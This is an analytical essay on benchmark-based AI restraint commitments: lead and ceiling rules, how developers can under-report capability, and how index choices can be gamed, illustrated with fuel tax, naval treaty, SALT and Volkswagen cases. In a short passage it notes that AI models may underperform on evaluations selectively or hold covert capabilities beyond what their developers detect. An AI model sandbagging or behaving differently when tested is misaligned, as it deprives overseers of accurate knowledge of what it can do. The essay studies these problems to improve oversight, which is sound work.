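Krakauer also reports trade-offs beneath the general factor. With that factor subtracted from the scores on the five tests, the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. This average is little evidence of specialisation, because when five tests count about equally towards a factor, subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that add up to roughly zero, which alone gives an average of about −0.25. The correlations between individual pairs of tests are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science rose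 and fell together (0.59), while those for school arithmetic and graduate-level science moved in opposite directions (−0.80).

Even if one factor explains most of the variance, it does not follow that capping some scores caps them all. Imagine three developers like the one in the example, except that they value a unit of capability at 6, 9 and 12. They choose 4, 6 and 8 units of each kind of capability if s = 0.5, and 12, 18 and 24 if s = −0.5. Tracked and untracked capabilities are perfectly correlated either way, because a developer with more to gain does more of everything. But a cap on x raises y when s = 0.5 and lowers it when s = −0.5. The studies above all looked at models whose developers wanted high scores on everything, so their data cannot show what happens when a developer wants to keep some scores low.

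Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes nearly the same distinction. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer can only improve a model by raising that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers fund them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. A lead rule would work well in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer could stop funding whatever the rule tracks and keep working on the rest.

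### How far developers can specialise

Developers that put more effort into some abilities than others provide a test of whether abilities rise together. Anthropic, for example, has concentrated on coding and on agents that carry out long tasks. When Epoch AI analysed the scores behind its index, the largest component was general capability, which accounted for about half the variance. That is well below Krakauer's 90%, probably because Epoch AI included a much wider range of benchmarks. A second, smaller component combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

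The second component was only borderline statistically significant, and the author treats it as weak evidence for the contingent world. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) supports the pattern. It calculated separate indices for the two fields and found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering, and worse in maths, than their overall score would predict. The maths gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had maths scores within one point of their overall score.

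This seems like a modest amount of specialisation for a company with such clear priorities. But Anthropic never had a reason to keep its maths scores low. It presumably welcomed any maths ability that came with the coding, whereas a developer close to a cap on maths would not. A developer that tried to specialise could therefore probably produce a larger gap than the one between Claude's scores. Composite indices are also open to this kind of gaming. A developer could let maths and vision slip by a few points, offset the loss with gains in software engineering, and publish the same overall score with a model that is more useful for building AI.

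Specialisation can go much further in systems built for one purpose. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game go and could do nothing else, so it would have scored close to zero on a general index.

Most models now go through two stages of training, which probably differ in how widely progress spreads across tasks. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and getting better at this tends to help with everything. This resembles the deep world. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks chosen by its developers, who reward success. Models with similar pretraining results can still differ in overall score. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three Claude models with nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index.

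The effect of reinforcement learning in one subject on performance in another varies a good deal. *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a 2026 survey of training environments, describes strong benefits between mathematics, code and science, and attributes them to how often all three appear in pretraining data. Training on abstract logic puzzles helps little with anything else, and training only on very hard problems can damage a model's performance on related, easier ones. So s is probably negative between maths and coding, close to zero between logic puzzles and most other things, and occasionally positive, even before counting the competition for chips and staff.

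A developer under a cap can also choose what to work on, and it would look for work that raises the untracked capabilities it can sell while affecting the tracked tests least. The average spillover in past training therefore overstates the spillover there would be under a lead rule.

Developers can't easily shift their effort to every untracked ability. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and many abilities are untracked because they are hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models for METR on tasks that need judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when the researchers asked models to design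 new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

A developer that shifted its investment from coding to research judgement could not expect the same progress. Progress would be easier on work that has checkable answers but no public benchmark, such as specialised tasks in accounting or chip design. Epoch AI notes that developers already invest heavily in training environments for particular industries.

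The objection is about half right. A cap that slowed pretraining, or that covered a broad index, would probably hold back a lot of untracked capability. A cap on a short list of public tests would hold back much less, because a developer could choose what to teach its model after pretraining. The danger people most want to limit is AI that speeds up AI research, which depends on both coding and judgement, and benchmarks cover only coding well.

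### How the frontier moves under a lead rule

The cap discussed so far is a fixed number. Under a lead rule, it rises whenever a rival releases a better model, and how fast it rises depends on who else has made the same promise.

Suppose one developer has accepted a lead rule and its main rival has not. Both start at 150 on some index. The rival improves by 10 points a year, and the bound developer could manage 14. It can comply by matching each of the rival's releases without exceeding it. After a year, both are at 160. Without the rule, the frontier would have been at 164, so the rule has lowered it by four points. If the rival improves faster than the bound developer could, the rule doesn't lower the frontier, because the bound developer would not have led anyway.

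Shadowing doesn't have to slow a developer's research much. The developer can finish a model that would score 164, keep it inside the company, and release it or a weakened version when the rival catches up. This delays the public release and gives the developer time for safety testing. But unless the rule also covers internal use, the developer can use the stronger model during those months to help build the next one.

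If advocates of lead rules are right that the company in front makes the others hurry, shadowing might also lead the rival to slow down. If the rival slowed from 10 points a year to 8, the frontier after a year would be at 158, and the rule would have lowered it by six points instead of four. The rival could also speed up to exploit a competitor that has promised not to overtake, and nobody has data on how rivals would respond.

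The lead among AI companies changes over time. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running discussion thread, that OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and its models set the frontier on Epoch AI's index for a while. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. A lead rule that applied only to Anthropic would have constrained it little in the first period and a great deal in the second. A company might sincerely accept such a rule while it is behind and find it intolerable a year later.

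Suppose every developer accepts a lead rule that allows no lead. Two companies are at 150 and a third is at 140. The third may rise to 150, but nobody may go to 151, so the frontier stops advancing. The rule then acts as a ceiling rule, at a level nobody chose for its safety. Developers put all further effort into untracked capabilities or hold it back until the rule changes.

The stop is fragile because a single newcomer that reaches 155 without having made the promise raises the limit for all the others. Better testing of an existing model also raises the limit. If a new set of tools lifts one company's old model from 150 to 153, its rivals can move up to 153. Two companies could also release models at 155 on the same morning, and each could say that it was not ahead of the other.

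A more practical rule would allow a small lead, but the frontier could then keep rising. Suppose every developer may lead by up to two points and the industry produces six major releases a year. The frontier starts at 150. Developer A releases a model at 152. Developer B follows with 154, then A with 156, B with 158, A with 160 and B with 162. The frontier has risen 12 points in a year, though no developer was ever more than two points ahead.

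A margin alone limits the size of each step but not the annual pace, which can reach the margin multiplied by the number of releases that use it. If the companies split their work into twelve smaller releases, the same two-point margin allows 24 points a year.

The effect of the 12-point allowance depends on how fast the frontier would have risen without it. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If the frontier had been rising by 7 points a year before such a change, the rule would have had no effect. A 90% acceleration would have raised that pace to 13.3 points, and the rule would then have held the frontier back by 1.3 points a year. A margin that is generous when negotiators agree on it can therefore start to limit progress later, which gives some protection against a sudden acceleration, provided the companies do not respond with more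 releases.

A two-point margin is also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI estimated Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A rival at 151 might be three points behind or more than seven. When the margin is smaller than the error, a developer that wants to release a model can usually find a defensible estimate that allows it.

Nobody has shown that an AI developer held a score down to honour a lead rule. The closest case is Anthropic's 2022 decision to keep the first Claude for safety research, which delayed a release but did not lower a score. Claude's weaker maths results are not evidence either, because a focus on coding customers is enough to explain them. No major developer has published a lead rule that uses a benchmark, so evidence of how organisations behave when they must stay on one side of a threshold has to come from elsewhere.

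### Cars, cruisers and missiles

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, which dates from 1978, applies to new cars with low fuel economy and rises in steps. At current rates, a carmaker owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 on one rated at 22.4. Economists call such a step a notch. Joel Slemrod, an economist who studied the tax, told R&D World that a carmaker may have reason to "marginally re-engineer its cars" to reach the lower-tax side of a notch.

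*Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers responded to the notches by adjusting fuel economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment, both under the tax and on the fuel economy labels that new cars must carry. English hospital targets produced the same threshold effect. The tax did achieve something, because a car that goes from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg through real engineering burns slightly less fuel, but it gave a carmaker at 22.5 no reason to improve further.

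Congress also left a large gap in the tax by exempting pickup trucks, minivans and sport utility vehicles, which few families drove in 1978. These vehicles later took over much of the American market. The tax was at most one cause, since cheap petrol and changing tastes had a lot to do with the shift. Still, a carmaker could sell families an inefficient vehicle without paying the gas guzzler tax, as long as it counted as a truck.

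Each country accepted the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because its rivals did, which makes the treaty closer to a lead rule. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 315,000 tons for Japan, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. It set no total for cruisers, but limited each ship to 10,000 tons and guns of up to 8 inches.

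Many cruisers of the First World War had been half that size or less. After 1922, all five countries began building cruisers at or near the limit, which became known as treaty cruisers. Japan's Myōkō class exceeded the limit by roughly a tenth. The countries continued in cruisers the competition that the treaty had closed off in battleships. A limit on each AI model would have the same gap, because developers could still build as many models at the limit as they liked.

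The treaty still served its main purpose for over a decade. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships and, with a few agreed exceptions, built no new ones. They also dealt with part of the cruiser problem in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited Britain to 15 heavy cruisers, the United States to 18 and Japan to 12. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

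In nuclear arms control, the problem was what was counted. Under the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. The United States had 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Launchers were sensible to count because each side could photograph the other's silos by satellite, but not the warheads inside the missiles.

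By then American engineers had already developed missiles that carried several warheads and could send each to a different target. By 1975 the United States had put Minuteman III missiles, with up to three warheads each, in 550 of its silos. Its 1,054 land-based launchers could then carry 2,154 warheads. At sea, it put around ten warheads on each Poseidon missile. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s.

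The agreement did not cause this, since the United States had started deploying such missiles in 1970, partly to get past Soviet missile defences. But it still allowed them, and once the number of launchers could not grow, extra warheads were the obvious way to add striking power. In the worked example's terms, the two sides capped x and kept buying y.

SALT I did stop the growth in land-based launchers, which the Soviet Union had been adding quickly in the late 1960s, and it gave both sides practice in checking compliance. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, would have limited launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. The two governments did not agree to an overall limit on warheads until 1991, when START I set it at 6,000 a side under the treaty's counting rules.

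## Under-reporting what a model can do

Nobody can observe an AI model's abilities the way each superpower could count the other's missile launchers from space in the 1970s. Outsiders depend on the scores that developers publish and on their own tests of released models. A developer can therefore appear to stay under a limit without changing its model, by letting people believe the model is weaker than it is.

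Under-reporting means publishing, or allowing others to publish, a score below what the developer's best model can reach. The definition leaves out intent because every developer under-reports a little, since no test draws out everything a model can do. A restraint commitment gives developers a reason to under-report more. The table lists seven forms, roughly from most innocent to most deceptive.

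| Form | Ordinary reason for it | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Light elicitation | Good prompts and tools take weeks of staff time | The test set-up, if the developer publishes it, and higher scores when other people test the same model |
| Small computing budget | Long tests are expensive | The budget, if published, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped |
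| Testing a weaker version | Models keep changing after testing begins | A mismatch between the tested version and the one on sale, if the developer labels both |
| Not publishing | Results help competitors | A missing result where rivals or earlier models have one |
| Keeping the best model internal | Safety checks, running costs, a shortage of chips | Almost nothing until the company or an employee mentions the model |
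| Classing a model as "not frontier" | A minor model may need less scrutiny | The label, the missing safety report and, if the model is on sale, its abilities |
| False figures | None | A result that nobody can reproduce, but only if outsiders can get the model |

The order is only rough, because a company can pick a small budget in bad faith or keep a model to itself for months out of worry about what the model might do.

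### Elicitation and the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how much scores depend on test conditions. Light elicitation can mean simply accepting a model's first answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, this raised the score by 9.3 percentage points over first answers alone. When the testing software also showed the model whether each answer was right before its next attempt, the gain was 25.2 points.

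A developer that reports only a model's first answers can fairly say that a customer would not know which of a dozen answers to believe. But a hacker can tell which answer works, because a break-in attempt either succeeds or fails. The low score may therefore be wrong for a safety rule even if it is right for a customer.

The computing budget matters at least as much for agents, which work on a task in many steps. Testers usually set it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent uses tokens as it tries things, reads the results and corrects its mistakes. If the budget runs out before the agent finishes, testers count the task as a failure.

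AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this work, compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task on a set of hacking exercises. For each model, the researchers estimated an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
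| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Difference | 1 hour 20 minutes | 10 hours |

Suppose the developer of the best model has accepted a lead rule with a two-hour margin, and the recent model in the second row is its closest rival. The leader is within the margin and can carry on if both companies test with 2.5 million tokens, but it is far over the margin and has to hold back if both test with 50 million. A margin stated as a ratio would be less sensitive to the token budget, since the leader's horizon is three times its rival's at the small budget and three and a half times at the large one.

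The token budgets also need to match. If the leading model's developer reports its horizon at 2.5 million tokens and the rival's developer reports at 50 million, the leader's horizon appears two hours shorter. If horizons rise smoothly between the two budgets, the leader would match the rival's reported horizon at about 7 million tokens. Its developer could therefore publish accurate figures and still make the model appear behind, level or ahead by choosing the budget.

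A low token budget is weak evidence of bad faith. AISI used 2.5 million tokens for its earlier estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing, and warned that this could be too little. It also found in that work that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last. Every tester has to stop somewhere, but stopping early hides what a model can do on the hardest tasks, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. The Last Ones, an AISI exercise that simulates an attack on a network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

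How much a developer can under-report depends on the benchmark. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, testers usually allow 1 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues raised this limit to 10 million, six models gained 11.7 points on average, although the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. A developer that wanted a low score would only have to keep to the usual limit. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. There is hardly a usual limit on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, where published tests have allowed the equivalent of about half a million to 16 million tokens.

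Token budgets also affect estimates of how fast the field is moving, which matters for any proposal to limit that speed. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that seemed to double every five months at the smaller budget would therefore double about every three months at the larger one.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores as a curve over a wide range of budgets, and comparing models only at matching budgets. This would solve most of the problem for models that outsiders can test. A curve that is still rising at the largest budget tested shows that the model can do more, even if nobody knows how much more.

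### Older versions and missing results

A model changes during development, and engineers save copies of it, called checkpoints. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. AISI's first evaluation used the older checkpoint. The newer one later became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Someone who had read only the first evaluation would have underestimated the model, although both checkpoints had the same name.

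Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and it supplied the stronger version. But a developer close to a limit could submit only an early checkpoint. An outsider could detect this only by knowing which version the evaluators had tested and which one the company was using.

Developers can also test thoroughly and withhold the results, sometimes for competitive reasons unrelated to restraint commitments. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures on how well its models predict text, but noted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He decided that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

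A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Anthropic withheld some of its own evidence. It had given METR unusually deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had taken place, so readers know that important evidence is missing. Without that right, they could easily have mistaken what remained for all the evidence.

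Competitive secrecy is a plausible motive in both cases, but it is also a convenient explanation for a company that wants to avoid a limit. An outsider who sees only the gap cannot tell which motive the company has.

### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap between public scores and real capability comes from models that developers use but have not released. Anthropic disclosed one in August 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model called Model 2, which was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which staff used heavily to write software and automate engineering work. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had no plan to release it. The overall difference in capability was small, and Model 2 was weaker than Mythos 5 in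 some areas. On an internal test made up of Anthropic's research tasks, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 85% for the company's human researchers.

On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which charts the company's progress since its first models. The charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The scores below are on AECI, Anthropic's internal composite index, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

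| Model | Status in early December 2026 | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | unreleased | 175.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | released | 176.4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | released | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, September | unreleased | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, November | unreleased | 186.3 |

Among released models, Anthropic was 3.0 points ahead of OpenAI. Its November model was 9.9 points ahead of anything OpenAI had released and 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between two earlier releases, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

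This does not prove that Anthropic was 9.9 points ahead. OpenAI also had an unreleased November model, and Anthropic had no AECI score for it. A score of 186 would have put the two companies practically level, and 190 would have put OpenAI in front. The three-point public lead is also uncertain. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public, so some of that lead may come from better elicitation.

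The charts are evidence of how little outsiders could have known before December 4, though they are a poor example of concealment because Anthropic published these scores voluntarily. The September model already outscored every released model on the chart, but Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models in METR's November update on abilities relevant to AI research. Anthropic conceded the general point in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it introduced its proposed metrics by writing that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

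### Lead rules for released and internal models

A lead rule has to specify which models it compares. It could compare only released models, only internal models, or a developer's internal models with its rivals' released ones.

On the December figures, a rule with a five-point margin would have required nothing of Anthropic if it counted only released models, because its lead was only three points. If the rule compared Anthropic's internal models with OpenAI's released ones, Anthropic would have had to hold back. If it compared both companies' internal models, nobody could have determined what it required, because no one had both scores.

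A practical advantage of counting only released models is that anyone can test them and argue about the result. It suits people whose main worry is that impressive launches make competitors hurry. It does little about the use of unreleased models for AI research.

Under-reporting can even shift the restraint onto a competitor. Suppose developer A has a model that would score 186 but has released only one that scores 175, and developer B releases a model that scores 178. If both have accepted a rule with no margin, B has to hold back, while A is free to use its much stronger unreleased model to build the next one.

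A rule that compared each developer's internal models with its rivals' released ones would remove this advantage, and each company could apply it without knowing anyone else's secrets. But several companies could be "in the lead" at once. If OpenAI's November model would have scored 184, it would have been 4.6 points ahead of Fable 5.2, while Anthropic's November model was 9.9 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. With a four-point margin, both companies would have had to hold back. People who want the industry to slow down would probably welcome that, though each company would then be waiting for the other to release something.

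Comparing everyone's internal models comes closest to the intent of a lead rule. Competitors would have to share current scores, directly or through a trusted third party, and agree on when an unfinished model starts to count. The most natural point is probably when staff begin using it for real work, because it can then help develop its successors. Competitors could still under-report in all the same ways, and outsiders could not run their own tests to catch them.

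### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

Some duties apply only to models that a company calls frontier models, so whether they apply depends as much on the label as on any score. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies a new model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, who said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card.

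AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards over GPT-4.1. OpenAI replied that the model performed better and ran faster than the older GPT-4o but was not at the frontier. That label looked odd because GPT-4.1 did better than some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

OpenAI had a reasonable case that GPT-4.1 was not "frontier" if the word meant its most capable model overall. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, it released o3, a model built for long chains of reasoning, which was stronger on hard problems. OpenAI also hid little about what GPT-4.1 could do, since any software developer could pay to use it, but the public lacked the results of its safety testing.

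The critics were right, however, to worry about who decides whether a model counts as frontier. The spokesperson's statement included no test or score that would have made GPT-4.1 a frontier model, so nobody could check the classification. A company that has a stronger unreleased model can also truthfully say that the one it is releasing is not its frontier model. In 2025 only a document depended on the classification. A similar judgement matters more under Anthropic's 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, because a company that decides a model falls just short can use it for AI research immediately.

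### Volkswagen's test mode

False figures are the most deceptive form of under-reporting. There is no well-documented case of an AI developer faking a low score, but in a famous case from the car industry, Volkswagen obtained misleadingly low emissions results by altering its cars rather than the results themselves. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road, it turned them down and emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

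Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem when they measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study published in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars met the standard in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its diesels for the following year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's first public notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million.

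Volkswagen's software was designed for the laboratory's test conditions, so more careful testing there would not have exposed the company. The researchers needed a different kind of test and a car that its maker was not supervising. They could easily get the car because Volkswagen had sold hundreds of thousands, yet nobody published such results until about six years after the first sales.

Outsiders can check a released AI model by comparing its official scores with what it does for ordinary users. They can't do this for an internal model. The developer chooses the copy that evaluators see and runs it on its own computers, like a carmaker that lets inspectors test a car only at the factory.

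Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but AI models can also underperform selectively without anyone intending it. Detection is unreliable, so Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own assessment that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Whether customers keep scores honest

Since developers also use their scores to win customers, one could object that commercial pressure already pushes them to show everything they have.

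The objection also applies to unreleased models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* considered rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic were each holding back a large model. Another publication had suggested that Anthropic was keeping its model to improve smaller ones, but Understanding AI replied that a company could do that and still sell the model. It argued that either company would have released a model that performed dramatically better than existing ones, even at a much higher price. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription at the time. Understanding AI thought it more likely that the models were not very impressive.

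Anthropic's Model 2 fits this reasoning quite well, as it was only slightly better than a model the company already had. The models on the December chart fit it less well. The September model scored 2.4 points above Fable 5.2 and was still unreleased in December, and the November model scored far above both. This shows that a company under strong commercial pressure can have a clearly better model and not sell it, at least for a few months. It doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding the models to avoid restraint, since safety testing or a shortage of chips could explain the delay. While a model is unreleased, the company can still use it to write code and run experiments.

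The objection is stronger for released models. Kaplan uses a version of it to defend composite indices, according to 机器之心. He argues that a developer that wants to look weaker on such an index has to either make its product worse, which hurts sales, or lie, which auditors have a good chance of noticing. He contrasts this with pretraining loss, which customers never see and which a developer can worsen while giving up almost nothing.

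Kaplan's argument depends on a developer reporting the same score to everyone. A developer could instead report a result at 2.5 million tokens to show that it complies with a limit and advertise a result at 50 million to customers. Both results would be accurate, and the product would be no worse. This is one of the easier tricks to catch, since anyone can compare the two documents. A commitment could rule it out by counting the highest score the company publishes anywhere.

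Customers also care about only some abilities. They want a model that writes good software, but few would leave because it scored badly on a test of knowledge about dangerous viruses. Volkswagen's buyers likewise cared about fuel economy and acceleration, and could not see the nitrogen oxides their cars emitted. A low result on a test of dangerous abilities may even help sales by making the model look safe. Commercial pressure therefore guards fairly well against low scores in programming and general usefulness, but poorly against low scores on the abilities that ceiling rules most often concern.

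## Influence over which benchmarks count

A developer can report every score honestly and still change what a restraint commitment requires of it by influencing which tests count and how heavily each is weighted. Composite indexes are the most open to this influence because someone has to decide how to combine dozens of dissimilar scores into one number.

### How an index turns many scores into one

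A plain average goes wrong when some scores are missing, since a model that has taken only easy tests will look brilliant. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which is how sharply scores rise as models get better. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links the three with this formula:

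expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that come closest to reproducing every score in the collection. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on P and has no score on Q, and model Y scores 50% on Q and has no score on P. A third model, Z, scores 73% on P and 50% on Q. By the formula, Z is 10 points above P's difficulty and level with Q's, so Q is 10 points harder than P. Y must then be 10 points more capable than X, although they have no test in common.

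With real data, different chains of comparison give slightly different answers, so the software calculates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI publishes the average and an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time. It then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The method uses only the scores that exist and doesn't count missing ones as zero or replace them with an average. This amounts to assuming that a model would do about as well on the missing tests as its other results predict.

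That assumption is reasonable if the missing results have nothing to do with how well a model would have scored. But suppose six equally informative results would separately put a model at 148, 150, 151, 153, 156 and 160, and together at about 153. If the developer never publishes the two best results, and nobody else runs those tests, the estimate falls to about 150.5. Epoch AI limits this problem by running many tests itself, and says it gives priority to frontier models, but it can't test models that developers keep to themselves.

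### Choices left to the index maker

The index depends on choices that people can dispute, even though its formula contains no weights.

| Choice | What Epoch AI does | What a different choice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Which benchmarks to include | Uses 41 | Fields with more tests have more influence |
| Which models to include | Requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% | Whether a very strong or very weak model has a score at all |
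| How many abilities to estimate | One | Where a specialised model ranks |
| How to set the scale | Fixes two well-known models at 130 and 150 | How much capability a two-point margin allows |
| When to recalculate | Adds new results periodically | The scores of models that have not changed |

The last row shows a problem for a ceiling rule, since a recalculation could move an existing model from 159 to 161 without any change to the model. Anyone setting a limit of 160 would have to specify which edition of the index applies.

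Estimating a single ability matters more for lead rules. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. Their results show that Claude is relatively strong at programming and weak on images, while Google's Gemini models tend to be the reverse. Adding another programming benchmark would therefore probably raise Claude's score relative to Gemini's, and adding another image benchmark would probably lower it.

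Two sensible indexes can also rank models differently. *Messier* (2026) built a capability scale from a separate collection of test results, using a simpler formula with no slopes, and compared its ranking of 74 models with Epoch AI's. The correlation between the rankings was 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is close agreement for most purposes, but if the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the indexes still disagree about which of two models is better in roughly one pair out of six. Most of these disagreements will involve models of similar strength, whose comparisons decide whether a lead rule applies.

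Changing the weights given to benchmarks can easily flip the order of two models. Suppose Model A scores 80 in coding and 60 in science, and its rival scores 70 and 72. The rival leads if both subjects count equally, but Model A leads if coding counts for 60% of the total.

| | Coding | Science | Equal weights | 60% coding, 40% science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| Rival | 70 | 72 | 71 | 70.8 |

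With equal weights, A is behind and its developer may continue. With 60% of the weight on coding, A leads, and under a rule that applies to any lead, however small, its developer has to hold back. A takes the lead when coding's weight passes about 54.5%, and nobody could show from first principles that 50% is right and 55% is wrong.

Under a lead rule, each company has a reason to praise the tests on which it does worse, which is the opposite of what one would expect from its advertising. A's developer gains if science counts for more, because its rival does better there, and the rival gains if coding counts for more.

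No one has to mention weights, either, because the argument for adding a test could be entirely about science. If the index maker adds a second science test that produces the same scores as the first and averages all three tests equally, A gets 66.7 and the rival 71.3. The rival's lead grows from 1 point to 4.7, which would exceed a two-point margin.

### Tests that no longer separate the best models

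Benchmarks also lose influence as models improve, because once a test is saturated, meaning that all the top models score near the maximum, it can't show which of them leads. Ho and colleagues give the example of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score almost perfectly, although o3 is clearly stronger.

Under the item-response formula, a benchmark quickly stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach 100%. On ARC-AGI, gaining five index points raises a model's expected score from 48% to 72% if it starts at 145, but only from 99.4% to 99.8% if it starts at 170. On a 400-question test, the second gain amounts to one or two answers, and a few faulty questions could hide it. A test that is far too hard also fails to distinguish between models, since they all score close to zero.

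A lead rule tied to a saturated benchmark would never apply to anyone, so a developer that wanted to avoid restraint could defend the familiar test and ask for more time to study any replacement. A composite index lasts longer because its maintainers can add harder tests, but they can still run out of them. Under Epoch AI's rule on which models to include, a model that scored above 90% on nearly every test would have too few informative results to receive a score. The strongest model in the world might then have no score for a lead rule to use.

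METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task AI models can complete. Skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the times of their successful attempts to set those tasks' lengths. The model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Since May 2026, the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

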